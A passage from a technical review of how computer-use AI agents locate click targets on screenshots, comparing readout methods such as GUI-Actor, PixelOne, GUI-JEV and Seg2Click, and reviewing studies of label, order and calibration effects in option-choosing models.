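A number tag 20 pixels wide and 14 high hides most of a 16-pixel icon. On a crowded toolbar, it may also cover the icon beside it. Number tags are especially confusing on calendars, calculators and spreadsheets, which already display numbers. If the program labels 15 June as item 12, a model asked to click 12 June may click 15 June instead.

Marks for single points can be large too. Bel's circle has a radius of about 2.5% of the screenshot's longer side, or 33 pixels on the shrunken screenshot in the toolbar example. The Save button is only 28 pixels wide, and a circle centred on it would reach just past the centres of Open and Print. The buttons stay visible because the circle is translucent, but Jev has to identify which one is in the middle.

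Changing the circle made little difference in *Bel*'s tests. Half-size, double-size, green and outline-only versions all improved step success by 4.4 to 4.9 points, against 4.6 for the standard circle. But these tests used the generous 14% rule, which can't detect confusion between neighbouring buttons. The gain on ScreenSpot-Pro is better evidence that the standard circle works on small targets, though *Bel* didn't test the other versions there.

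Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their markers may sometimes hide details of tiny elements in dense layouts, but they don't measure how often. Their critic is partly protected because it also receives the unmarked screenshot. Other systems could do the same, though they would have to process a second image, or they could place each tag outside its element and connect it with a thin line. Researchers could measure the harm directly by scoring the same candidates with different marks on small, closely spaced targets, and counting a choice as correct only if the point is inside the right target.

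## Choosing among regions and pixels in one model pass

The model already divides a screenshot into small squares, often 28 or 32 pixels wide, and represents each one as a visual token. These squares can serve as the candidate list, so the program doesn't have to draw candidates on the screenshot. Like the cells of a grid, the squares cover the whole screenshot but have no names, and the program still has to find the right point within the chosen square.

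This approach also saves the model from writing coordinates token by token. In a single-pass readout, a small extra network, called a head, computes the click position from the model's one pass over the screenshot and instruction. Tian and colleagues counted an average of 10.7 passes per click for UI-Venus-2-9B, which writes short answers, and 34.7 for GUI-Owl-1.5, which writes longer ones.

### GUI-Actor and the case against written coordinates

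GUI-Actor (2025) adds a special token to the model's input and compares it with the visual token for each square of the screenshot. Squares that match better score higher. During training, every square that overlaps the target's box counts as correct. At run time, GUI-Actor can propose several regions at once, and a separate verifier model can choose among them.

Its developers objected to written coordinates for three reasons. Nothing ties the number "196" to the model's visual input at that position, so the model has to learn the connection from examples. Training usually rewards one exact point, even though a click anywhere on the button would work. Written coordinates also require pixel precision, but the model receives visual information in much larger squares.

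The last objection applies to GUI-Actor too. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Seg2Click*, point out that one square can contain part of the target, part of a neighbouring control and some background, yet it gets only one score. In the toolbar example, a 32-pixel square from 160 to 192 horizontally contains the right half of Open and the first 12 pixels of Save. A click on the square's centre lands on the right-hand edge of Open.

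GUI-Actor nevertheless did well for its time. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as its base model, it hit 42.2% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. Jedi, which writes coordinates using the same base model, hit 36.1%. The verifier raised GUI-Actor's score to 45.9%. However, the two systems had different training data, so the readout may not explain the difference.

### The right position inside the model, the wrong one in its answer

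*Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, by Neo, Zheng and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that writing coordinates can introduce errors. It tests UI-TARS 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes its clicks as text. Each image showed one coloured square on a plain grey background, and the model was instructed to click the square. The square filled exactly one of the 289 positions in a 17 × 17 grid, so it matched one visual token. Using five colours at each position gave 1,445 images.

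UI-TARS clicked the square in 413 of them, or 28.6%. In another 837 it clicked one position too low, and in 76, two positions too low. According to the paper's abstract, the model misses about half the time, but the miss rate from these counts is 71%. The model gave high probabilities to the digits it wrote, even when they were wrong.

The researchers then trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal state. Around layer 14, a probe could recover the square's true position with an average error of less than 10 pixels. The square extends 14 pixels from its centre in each direction, so a click at the probe's estimate would usually hit it. The model had represented the right position partway through its computation but then output a different one.

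Replacing parts of the model's internal state with the corresponding parts from an image where the square was elsewhere helps locate where the answer takes shape. The replacements had a strong effect in layers 21 to 25, at the marker that opens the coordinates. This suggests that the error arises late, when the model turns a position into digits.

The cause is still unclear. Neo and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from real interfaces that clickable things tend to be below the features that stand out, but they didn't test this. An error in converting coordinates can also shift every click in one direction, but a scaling error would normally move clicks sideways too, and about 92% of these clicks were in the correct column.

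The failure rate is a poor guide to performance on ordinary screens, since an earlier UI-TARS model of the same size hit 91.6% of the targets in ScreenSpot-v2. The internal evidence is more useful because it shows that a model can fail to write a position that a simple readout could have recovered.

Another response is to make coordinates easier for the model to produce. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, from ServiceNow, attributes many errors to converting image squares into pixel coordinates, a step that breaks down on screens larger than those in the training data. It gives the model position markers called RULER tokens.

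### Fixed bins on a shrunken screenshot

GUI-Decisions and GUI-Swift, the fixed-bin models mentioned earlier, also choose a position without writing coordinates. At set places in its output, each model assigns a probability to every bin, using the same output layer that it would use to choose words. If a bin centred at 188 pixels had a probability of 0.4 and the next, centred at 203, had 0.6, a weighted average would put the click at 197.

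On an Nvidia H200 graphics processor, GUI-Decisions-31B took an average of 0.138 seconds per target and GUI-Swift-4B took 0.120. GUI-Decisions-31B hit 86.64% of the targets in ScreenSpot but only 12.02% in ScreenSpot-Pro.

Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to bins that cover more pixels on larger screens and to models shrinking large screenshots before processing them. They didn't test the two causes separately, but the shrinking looks severe enough to explain much of the drop. GUI-Decisions-31B represents the whole screenshot with at most 280 visual tokens. On a 2560 × 1440 screen, each token then covers an area about 115 pixels square. The average ScreenSpot-Pro target on such a screen is about 51 pixels wide, so it fills only a fifth of a token's area, and finer bins can't restore the detail lost in shrinking.

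A bigger model didn't help either. GUI-Decisions-2B, which reads images of up to about a million pixels, scored 13.98% on ScreenSpot-Pro, slightly more than the 31-billion-parameter version. GUI-Swift-4B, adapted from the coordinate-writing model GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, scored 29.22%. GUI-Owl-1.5-4B scored 66.10% but took about eight times as long as GUI-Swift-4B.

### PixelOne chooses a square, then a pixel

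PixelOne keeps the screenshot at full size and divides it into squares of 32 × 32 pixels. In a single run, it chooses a square and then one of the 1,024 pixels inside it. The 1512 × 982 screen in the toolbar example becomes 48 columns and 31 rows, or 1,488 squares, four of which overlap Save.

The first choice uses a head from VideoJEV, a model built to choose among written answers and time intervals in a video. For each square *j*, the head compares the model's state *h* at that square with its state *q* after the instruction:

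$$a_j=\alpha\,\frac{(W_k h_j)^{\top}(W_q q)}{\lVert W_k h_j\rVert\,\lVert W_q q\rVert}+b,\qquad \alpha=10$$

*W*ₖ and *W*_q are learned transformations, and *b* is a constant. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two transformed states, which ranges from −1 to 1. After the softmax, a square whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets *e* ≈ 2.7 times the other's probability. A difference of 0.5 makes it about 150 times as likely.

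The same formula can score a written option if *h* is the model's state at the end of that option. Tian and colleagues use this to train PixelOne with a slower teacher model, which runs the three-round search described earlier by choosing rows and columns from written lists. For each target, the teacher runs the language model three times and encodes five images.

#### What the search model passes on

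The teacher first learned from correctly chosen crops. The researchers then let it search on its own and added the crops it visited, including wrong ones, to its training. This prepared it for situations its own mistakes create.

PixelOne starts with the teacher's weights. It also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to different parts of the screen, but only when the teacher's final click was correct. Parts of the screen the teacher never examined don't count as wrong answers. Together, the weights and probabilities raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 12.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter version and by 3.6 points for the 35-billion-parameter one. The larger model had less to gain because it started from a much higher score.

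#### Training the winning pixel

The second choice has the problem shown in the earlier example, where ten correct pixels have a probability of 0.09 each but the agent clicks a wrong one that has 0.10. An ordinary training method barely corrects this, because it penalises the model by −log of the total probability inside the target, which here is only −log 0.90 ≈ 0.11. Spreading the same 90% evenly over twenty pixels would leave the penalty unchanged, even though each correct pixel's probability would fall further below 0.10.

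Tian and colleagues instead compare each correct pixel *k* with all the wrong pixels in the same square. In terms of probabilities, their penalty is

$$\ell_k=\log\left(1+\frac{P_{\text{outside}}}{p_k}\right)$$

where *P*_outside is the total probability of the wrong pixels. In the example, the penalty is log(1 + 0.10 / 0.09) ≈ 0.75. If it falls below log 2 ≈ 0.69 for any correct pixel, that pixel has more probability than all the wrong ones combined, so the click must hit.

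The researchers tested this by training only the pixel head and leaving the choice of squares unchanged. The new penalty raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 4.1 points. The average probability inside the target barely changed (77.4% with the ordinary method and 76.8% with the new one), so the gain came from ranking the pixels better.

Applying the penalty to the best fifth of the correct pixels worked better than applying it only to the best one. With the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 44.97% to 48.89% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 40.20% to 46.47% on OSWorld-G.

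Choosing the right square is still harder than choosing the right pixel within it. In one experiment with the larger model, the chosen square contained part of the target for 1,075 of the 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro items, and the chosen pixel hit the target in 890 of those. The model missed 506 targets by choosing the wrong square and another 185 by choosing the wrong pixel. This version of the model hit 73% of text targets but 29% of icons.

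### GUI-JEV's pointer

GUI-JEV also chooses a square and then a position inside it, but Dong and colleagues built it to choose whole actions. They add four markers to the model's input, one for each action it can return from a single screenshot. A fifth marker determines how many of those actions the executor uses. For each action, separate heads choose one of 13 operation types and fill in details such as the mouse button, a key combination from a list of 192, or a scroll amount from a list of 82.

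If the action needs a position, a pointer compares its marker with every square of the current screenshot:

$$p_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i^{\top}k_j}{\sqrt{512}}\right)$$

Here *q* represents the action and *k* a square, each as 512 numbers. The program takes the square with the highest probability, and another head chooses one cell of an 8 × 8 grid inside it. Counting from zero, with *c* for the square's column, *u* for the cell's column and *G* for the number of columns on the screen, the horizontal position as a fraction of the screen's width is

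$$x=\frac{8c+u+\tfrac12}{8G}$$

The vertical position works the same way. Suppose the model divides the toolbar example's screen into 47 columns and 31 rows. The centre of Save falls in column 6 and row 2. Within that square, it falls in column 0 and row 2 of the small grid, whose cells are each about 4 pixels wide. The formula gives 0.129 across and 0.075 down, which the program returns as (129, 75) on the 0–999 scale. The executor clicks at about (195, 74), well inside the button.

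Dong and colleagues tested how much the small cells matter by rounding the final position to coarser grids, without changing the model or the squares it chose.

| Grid inside the chosen square | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| None (click the square's centre) | 40.54% |
| 2 × 2 | 66.67% |
| 4 × 4 | 76.53% |
| 8 × 8 | 79.95% |

The full grid raised accuracy from 16.16% to 60.10% on the smallest quarter of targets. On ScreenSpot-v2, where targets are larger, it added only 3.22 points. Only the precision of the click changed, so this is strong evidence that choosing a square isn't enough for small targets.

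The pointer can choose only positions that are already visible. If the first action opens a menu, the second can't reliably click an item inside it, because all four actions are based on a screenshot taken before the menu opened. GUI-JEV can return one action and wait for a new screenshot, but that requires another run. For a drag, it returns two actions: one moves the cursor to the starting point, and the other drags from there to the end.

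### Written options on the same benchmarks

Models that choose among written options did badly when Dong and colleagues tested them on ScreenSpot-Pro. VideoJev scored 8.03% and SII-DECISION-27B 10.56%, compared with 79.95% for GUI-JEV. But the researchers don't explain, even in the appendix, what options they gave these models.

The choice of options makes an enormous difference. Tian and colleagues also tested VideoJev, as released, by asking it to choose rows and columns from written lists. They clicked the centre of the chosen cell after one, two or three rounds of zooming:

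| Rounds of choosing | Accuracy of the released 35-billion-parameter VideoJev on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20% |
| 2 | 13.98% |
| 3 | 50.16% |

After one round, VideoJev chose the right cell 52.25% of the time, but the centre of that cell nearly always missed the target. The 8.03% that Dong and colleagues report is between the results for one round and two, so it could reflect coarse options more than an inability to find the target.

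After 1,000 training updates, the same three-round search reached 67.36%. The corresponding general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 59.96% when it wrote coordinates. Written options can therefore work well for clicking if they divide the screen finely enough. But the search was slower, taking 3.5 seconds per target on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 2.7 seconds for written coordinates and less than one second for PixelOne.

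### How much the readout contributes to accuracy

GUI-JEV and PixelOne score well, but their developers changed both the training and the readout. Comparing each system with a coordinate-writing model from the same base gives a better idea of how much the readout contributes. The table gives accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Base model | Writing coordinates | Single-pass readout | What else differs |
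|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.03% | 55.34% (PixelOne) | PixelOne had extra training on more than 200,000 targets |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.96% | 63.50% (PixelOne) | The same extra training |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 66.10% | 29.22% (GUI-Swift) | GUI-Swift limits the size of the image |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 67.40% | 57.24% (GUI-JEV, first stage) | GUI-JEV had extra training on about 2 million targets |
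| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.76% | 44.28% (Seg2Click) | Same training data, but Seg2Click has a larger trainable part |

The smaller PixelOne model matched its base on ScreenSpot-Pro, despite its extra training for the task, and scored 2.5 to 2.8 points higher on the two easier ScreenSpot benchmarks. The larger PixelOne model scored higher than its base on ScreenSpot-Pro but lower on OSWorld-G (68.82% compared with 76.47%), which left its average over four benchmarks slightly below the base's.

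GUI-JEV's score changed substantially during training, even though its readout stayed the same. After the first stage, which taught it only to find targets, it scored 10 points below its base model. The second stage added examples of general computer use and raised its score to 75.77%, and the third raised it to 79.95%. Dong and colleagues didn't give a coordinate-writing model the same training, so it's unclear how much of the final 12.55-point lead over the base comes from the readout.

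PixelOne-Pro, for which the researchers trained the entire model on 500,000 targets, scored 68.12% with 4 billion parameters and 72.04% with 35 billion. UI-Venus-2-9B, which writes coordinates, also scored 72.04%. It averaged 84.96% over the four benchmarks, the best result in Tian and colleagues' comparison, while the larger PixelOne-Pro averaged 83.77%. Writing coordinates therefore doesn't limit a model to low accuracy.

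#### Seg2Click's matched comparison

The Seg2Click comparison is the fairest of these because Wang and Huang trained the alternatives themselves. Seg2Click estimates the probability that each pixel of the processed screenshot belongs to the target. The program keeps the pixels with a probability of at least 0.5, finds the largest connected area and clicks its centre.

Wang and Huang compared Seg2Click with two alternatives, written coordinates and their own reproduction of GUI-Actor. All three used Qwen3.5-0.8B and the same dataset of about a million screenshots.

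| Readout | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written coordinates | 86.48% | 88.92% | 42.76% |
| GUI-Actor, one score per square | 87.26% | 89.47% | 39.41% |
| Seg2Click, one score per pixel | 87.42% | 89.94% | 44.28% |

On the 1,581 items of ScreenSpot-Pro, Seg2Click made 24 more correct clicks than the model that writes coordinates. That difference would be statistically significant in a paired test only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 150 items, and separately trained models could easily disagree on more. Seg2Click also had 40.6 million trained parameters, compared with 13.3 million for the model that writes coordinates, and Wang and Huang caution that this extra capacity could explain part of the gain.

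Seg2Click's lead over GUI-Actor is much better supported. It hit 77 more targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, which would be statistically significant even if the two models disagreed on nearly every item. Extra capacity is also less likely to explain the lead here, because a smaller Seg2Click head scored the same 44.28% with slightly fewer trainable parameters than GUI-Actor. Like the test of GUI-JEV's small cells, this result suggests that a region readout needs to distinguish positions within each square. GUI-Actor, which gives each square only one score, did worse on small targets than a model that wrote the coordinates.

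Even with finer output and a 9-billion-parameter base, Seg2Click hit only 23% of targets that fill at most 0.01% of the screen, equivalent to a square about 19 pixels wide on a 2560 × 1440 display. It can also mark too large an area. In the toolbar example, an area covering both Save and Print would have its centre in the gap between them. Wang and Huang show similar misses on neighbouring alignment buttons and colour swatches.

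### Where the time goes

The case for a single-pass readout is stronger on speed. PixelOne-4B averaged 0.317 seconds per target, about a fifth of the 1.501 seconds Qwen3.5-4B took to write coordinates.

Part of that saving comes from the length of Qwen3.5-4B's written answers. Qwen used about 43 runs per target, while UI-Venus-2-9B used fewer than 11. If Qwen's first run took as long as PixelOne's only run, an answer as short as UI-Venus's would have cut Qwen's time to about 0.6 seconds. PixelOne would then be about twice as fast, rather than nearly five times as fast.

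On large screenshots the speed advantage can almost disappear, because processing the image takes up most of the time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the 35-billion-parameter PixelOne-Pro took 0.849 seconds on average and UI-Venus-2-9B took 0.902. PixelOne-Pro was slower on the most time-consuming items. It finished 95% of runs within 2.557 seconds, compared with 2.105 seconds for UI-Venus. The bin-based models stay fast on these screens by processing a smaller image, which is also a likely reason they miss so many targets.

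All these times run from when the program has the screenshot to when it has a position to click. They exclude capturing the screen, executing the click and waiting for the page to respond, so a whole task speeds up by less than the click decision does.

### When the target isn't in the image

Like other methods that choose from a closed list, PixelOne always picks a square, even if the target isn't on the screen. Its teacher estimates whether the target is visible in each crop, but PixelOne returns only a click, and Tian and colleagues didn't test it on screenshots without the target. GUI-JEV can wait or end the task instead of clicking, but once it chooses to click, its pointer has to pick a square.

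Seg2Click is closer to being able to refuse, because it estimates each pixel's probability separately and all of them can be below 0.5. When that happens, its program still clicks, at the average position of all the pixels weighted by their probabilities, instead of reporting a missing target. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the base, this happened only once on ScreenSpot-Pro, where every target is visible. A developer could change the program to take a new screenshot or scroll instead, but Wang and Huang didn't test whether all the probabilities fall below 0.5 when the target is missing.

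## Experiments on how models choose among listed options

To find out why a model chose the wrong entry, an experiment can keep the question the same and change only the names, order or number of the options. If the model's choice changes but the right answer doesn't, the cause must be the change to the list or random variation between runs. Comparing the scores of whole systems can't show the cause, because the systems differ in too many ways.

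Most of these experiments use text questions, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Applying their results to screen positions is an inference until someone repeats the experiments with clicks.

### Names that compete with definitions

A typed decision model usually receives each option as a short name with a longer definition. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows the name or the definition when the two conflict.

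The researchers used 1,200 two-option questions from four tasks, including checking invoices and sorting security alerts. One question is whether a person should inspect an automated run. Normally "yes" means that someone should and "no" means that nobody needs to. The researchers swapped the two definitions and changed nothing else. A model that follows the definitions should then answer "no" wherever it had answered "yes". They counted a flip when the model kept the same name and therefore chose the opposite definition.

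| Option names | Flips, Laya (an open model) | Flips, Jev |
|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 76.9% | 32.5% |
| false/true | 49.7% | 31.9% |
| negative/positive | 48.3% | 4.2% |
| 0/1 | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| A/B | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Random strings, such as "xg6a6" | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Laya's flip rate was 70.4 percentage points higher with yes/no than with 0/1, and Jev's was 30.4 points higher. Up to 1.3% of Jev's decisions changed when the researchers repeated the same request, so its results with neutral names are close to random variation.

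The researchers also measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case where the condition holds gets a higher score than one where it doesn't. Perfect ranking gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. With yes/no names, swapping the definitions cut Laya's AUC from 93.8% to 23.2%, so it mostly ranked the cases backwards, which moving the threshold can't fix. Jev's AUC fell from 81.5% to 58.1%, slightly better than guessing.

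#### Where the problem comes from

In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) traced the problem in open models to the text the model receives. Laya's program writes each option as its name followed by its definition. The program for Von, another open model, sends only the definition and uses the name to report the answer.

PolicyBench is a set of 3,500 artificial support tickets in which only the options' definitions state the rule for escalating a ticket. With options named "escalate" and "hold", one version of Laya was right 74.2% of the time. Renaming them A and B raised this to 89.3%, even though the original names had matched their definitions. Von scored 85.2% with both sets of names.

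The researchers then changed the line of code that writes the options, without retraining either model. With the names removed, Laya scored 89.1% whatever the options were called. With the names added, Von became sensitive to them. This is strong evidence that including the names causes the sensitivity in these two models, but the researchers didn't test Jev, whose code is closed. Neutral names also raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, by 12 points, so the problem isn't limited to typed decision models.

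Neutral option names don't always improve accuracy. On classification tasks where the names described the answers well, removing them lowered Laya's accuracy from 84.9% to 80.7%. On 683 questions with three to sixteen options, Sun and colleagues found that replacing Laya's option names with letters lowered its accuracy much more, from 56.4% to 27.8%.

The likely lesson for click lists is to use numbers as identifiers and put everything else the model needs in the descriptions. This should help most when a control's name could mislead the model. A button that deletes a file might have the internal name "btn_ok", or a dialog might ask "Discard changes?" when the user's goal requires "No". The description still has to include the visible word "No", so using a number can weaken the name's effect but not remove it.

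Renaming the options works better than telling the model to ignore their names. Renaming raised Laya's accuracy on PolicyBench by 15.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the instruction. Developers should also avoid negative questions. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, Laya and Von gave nearly the same probabilities as before, so most of the answers they had gotten right became wrong.

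### The order of the list

An agent often receives its list of options in the order of the page or accessibility tree. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consider, Then Choose* that a change in page layout can therefore change the agent's answer even if the right control is still there.

Shuffling the options once per question on five text benchmarks changed an average of 5.3% of Jev's answers and 13.2% of GPT-6 Luna's. For a version of the language model Qwen3-8B adapted to choose among options, the share of changed answers on a set of banking questions rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with twenty.

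Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. They showed each question in as many orders as it had options, so that every option appeared once in every position, and counted a question as correct only if the model answered correctly in every order. Under this rule, OpenAI's Decisions kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options but only 44.2% with 151.

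Those figures overstate the effect of list length, because the model had four chances to fail in one test and 151 in the other. They help judge whether an answer would stay the same under any change of layout, but they don't give the error rate for a single layout.

Their most relevant test for clicking uses recorded web tasks from Mind2Web. When success required the right choice in every order of the options, the most robust of the ten models kept 88.8% of its average success on the first step and 53.8% over five steps. Small order effects can therefore add up over a task, although this test compares choices with a recording and doesn't run the website.

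#### Close decisions change most

Huang and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B score each option on its own, so that order couldn't affect the scores. Shuffling the full list changed more than a third of the answers when the leading option had less than 0.8 of the total probability, and 7% when it had at least 0.999. Most changes involved one of the model's three highest-scoring options.

Much of models' sensitivity to option order seems to depend on the particular question, rather than on a general preference for the first entry or any other position, which would be easy to correct. Liu and colleagues estimated each position's average advantage and divided it out, but the gap between average and worst-case accuracy grew from 10.4 to 12.5 points. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that, for a question with twelve options, training on shuffled lists removed any detectable advantage for a position but only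 reduced the flip rate from 13.0% to 10.7%.

Developers who control the model can change how it processes the list. Liu and colleagues got their best results with tree attention, in which the model processes each option separately alongside the question and compares the options only at the end. The order of the options had no effect on their trained version, which had the same average accuracy as the ordinary model, 67.9%.

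Developers who use a hosted model can shorten the list before the model makes its final choice. Huang and colleagues' method, Runoff, scores each option separately, keeps at least the top three and compares those in every rotation. With 20 options and three kept, the model reads 20 + 3 × 3 = 29 option entries, compared with 20 × 20 = 400 for every rotation of the full list. Runoff reduced the share of Jev's answers that changed from 5.3% to 0.9%, and the remaining changes come from Jev answering identical requests differently. It works less well on reasoning questions, where the scoring step more often drops the right option. Runoff closely resembles the procedure that TypeSafe describes for long lists, but these tests stopped at 20 options.

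### Longer lists and near-duplicates

Adding an irrelevant option to a list should not change the relative odds of choosing the existing ones. If Save is twice as likely to be chosen as Open, it should still be twice as likely after Help is added. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested this in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* with nearly 300,000 calls to Jev, following a preregistered plan.

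One experiment compared the correct label with the most probable wrong one, on questions where both had some probability. Adding even one unrelated option changed the odds between the two labels by more than the random variation between runs. Padding the list to 255 options typically changed the odds by a factor of about 2.8. If an agent were twice as likely to click Save as Open, a change that large could make Open somewhat more likely than Save.

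Accuracy fell much less. Over all the questions in this test, Jev was right 85.3% of the time with two options and 81.4% with 255 when the added options came from unrelated subjects. When they came from the same subject, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. A long list can make the probabilities hard to compare with those from a short list, even when accuracy drops only slightly.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label changed Jev's top answer on 15% of banking questions, compared with 5–6% for other added options. The correct label lost very little probability, because the paraphrase took most of its probability from the original wrong label. Neutral names such as "Option 37" didn't reduce the effect of similar options.

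Near-duplicates on a screen could cause a problem because two entries for the same control divide its probability, as grid points on the same button do. If the list contains Save twice and the model splits its original probability of 0.94 evenly, each entry gets 0.47. A program that requires 0.9 then won't click unless it adds the two together.

Different controls with similar descriptions, such as the twenty "Delete" buttons in the inbox example, are harder to handle, because adding their probabilities wouldn't show which one to click. Between 74% and 88% of wrong clicks in the five datasets examined in *ConClick* (2026) landed on another interface element, which suggests that models often confuse controls. Different models sometimes chose the same wrong element. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, found that adding harmless icons to a screenshot could also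 draw clicks away from the target.

### Tournaments for very long lists

If a list has too many options for one request, a program can split it into groups, have the model choose from each group, and then have it choose again from the selected options. Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026) use this method in MMDM, a benchmark of 5,448 text questions with up to 1,024 options each. When a question has one correct answer, the program keeps the most probable option from each group and repeats the process until the remaining options fit in one request.

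Splitting the candidates into groups and advancing only the top choice from each can eliminate the right answer before the model has compared it with most of the others. Suppose an agent divides 600 candidates into three groups of 200. The first group contains both the Save button and the word "Save" from the document. The model gives the word 0.50 and the button 0.45, so only the word advances. The other two groups contain no good match, and Help and Zoom advance from them. In the final round, the word "Save" might get 0.97 against those two. The executor then clicks the word in the document, and the high score makes the choice look nearly certain.

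Rajput and colleagues' results show that Jev's odds depend on the other options, so some groupings can change the tournament's winner. If the model ranked every pair of entries the same way whatever else was on the list, the tournament would always return the winner of the full list.

If several entries advance, the correct one is less likely to be eliminated early, but the final choice is harder. The same tradeoff applies when a program searches the screen in rounds and keeps two branches.

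Some instructions also depend on the whole list. "Click the second Delete button" is unclear if the first one is in another group, unless the program has already recorded the buttons' order. Shen and colleagues don't split questions whose options depend on one another, and they count a model as failing if such a question exceeds the model's limit.

Jev and Microsoft Decision-1 differed by about seven points on questions with two to four options and by more than 37 points on those with 129 to 1,024. The larger gap is hard to attribute to tournaments because the longer lists also contain a different mix of tasks, and only 94 questions in the whole benchmark have more than 255 options.

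### What a probability of 0.9 means

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. A model can choose well without being calibrated. In Shen and colleagues' test, OpenJev, an open model, gave the answers in its highest confidence band an average probability of about 97%, but only 87% of them were correct.

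Calibration matters for a rule such as "click only above 0.9". Suppose a correct click is worth *g*, a wrong click costs *c*, and declining to click costs nothing. The expected value of clicking is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*, so the agent should click when

$$p>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

A threshold of 0.9 is right if a wrong click does nine times as much harm as a correct click does good. An agent could use a lower threshold for opening a menu than for deleting a file. In both cases, *p* has to be the real chance that the click is correct.

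#### Two questions about the same fact

In *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared models' probabilities with known correct values. One kind of task described a bag of coloured tokens. If 12 of 20 tokens are red, the correct probability of drawing red is 0.6. The researchers asked 13 systems a separate yes/no question about each colour and a Choice question with all four colours as options. They counted a threshold decision as wrong if the model's probability and the true one fell on opposite sides of the threshold. For example, if the true probability is 0.6 and the model answers 0.9, a program that acts above 0.7 will act when it shouldn't.

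Across thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and two other kinds of task, GPT-6 Luna's yes/no answers led to wrong decisions 0.1% of the time, compared with 16.5% for its Choice answers. Ignoring the text and treating every option as equally likely led to wrong decisions 13.9% of the time. For three of the 13 systems, both question types did worse than ignoring the text.

Neither yes/no questions nor Choice was always better. On the bags, one hosted model, d1-ultra, did better with yes/no questions in the first run but better with Choice in one of two runs about 11 days later. The average error of Jev's Choice probabilities on the bags fell from 0.210 in version 1.13 to 0.037 in version 1.14, so a threshold set for one version may not suit the next.

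A repair that works on one task can also make results worse on another. The researchers replaced the Choice probabilities with the yes/no answers divided by their sum. If the answers for four colours were 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, dividing by 1.3 would give 0.54, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.08. This reduced the error of 10 systems on the bags, but increased the error of five of those systems on sentences that 100 people had classified. Adjusting the probabilities with labelled examples from the sentence task helped all 13 systems.

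These tasks test whether a model can report a known probability, which isn't quite the same as estimating how likely a click is to be right. It is still fairly safe to infer that developers should set the threshold using labelled clicks from their own application, with the same question type and list-building program, and recheck it after a model update. If 400 test clicks pass the threshold and 90% are correct, the 95% confidence interval extends about three percentage points either way.

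#### Confident answers that depend on the list

A confidence threshold can miss the errors described earlier. In Huang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B's average confidence in its full-list answers stayed at 93% or more, even on the uncertain questions where shuffling the options changed over a third of the answers. Many of those answers would pass a 90% threshold. The problem was worse in Azizi and colleagues' classification tasks where names contradicted definitions. Laya tended to be more confident when it was wrong, so raising the threshold would mainly remove correct answers.

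Separate yes/no questions give steadier probabilities. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev about each option separately, adding other options barely changed the ratio between the yes probabilities. But choosing the option with the highest yes probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than asking one Choice question. An agent could therefore use Choice to pick an entry and a yes/no question, with its own threshold, to decide whether to click it, much as *Bel* scores each action separately.

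Another useful sign that a model's choice is correct is that it makes the same choice from two versions of the list. On PolicyBench, Laya chose the same definition under ordinary and neutral names in 81% of cases. Of those answers, 89.2% were correct, compared with 74.2% of all its answers under ordinary names. An agent could shuffle its list of controls and click only if it chose the same one both times, although it could still choose a convincing look-alike twice.

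A doubtful answer can also lead to more reasoning instead of ending the task. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Decision Models*, tested a model with a gate, set at 0.9, that sends some questions to a further round of written reasoning. The gate sent 35.9% of 1,000 questions, and accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.9%. On the 100 questions with images, it rose from 88% to 94%. They didn't compare the gate with sending the same number of randomly chosen questions, so the gain may come mainly from the extra reasoning.

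### A perturbation test for click lists

Azizi and colleagues note that only 1 of 27 relevant studies in Tang and Zheng's review had tested whether renaming the options changes the decision. A developer could easily run the same kind of test on a click list by starting with screens whose correct controls are known and changing one thing at a time.

| Change | What stays fixed | What the agent should do | What to report |
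|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | Everything | Click the same control | Clicks that change by chance |
| Shuffle the order | Each control's identifier and description | Click the same control | Changed clicks, and accuracy in each order |
| Rename the identifiers | Order and descriptions | Click the same control | Changed clicks for numbers, random strings and ordinary names |
| Remove the target and any entry with the same effect | All other entries | Decline to click | Wrong clicks, including those above the threshold |
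| List the target twice | All other entries | Click either copy | Changed clicks, and the copies' combined probability |
| Add a look-alike that does something else | All original entries | Click the same control | Clicks that move to the look-alike |

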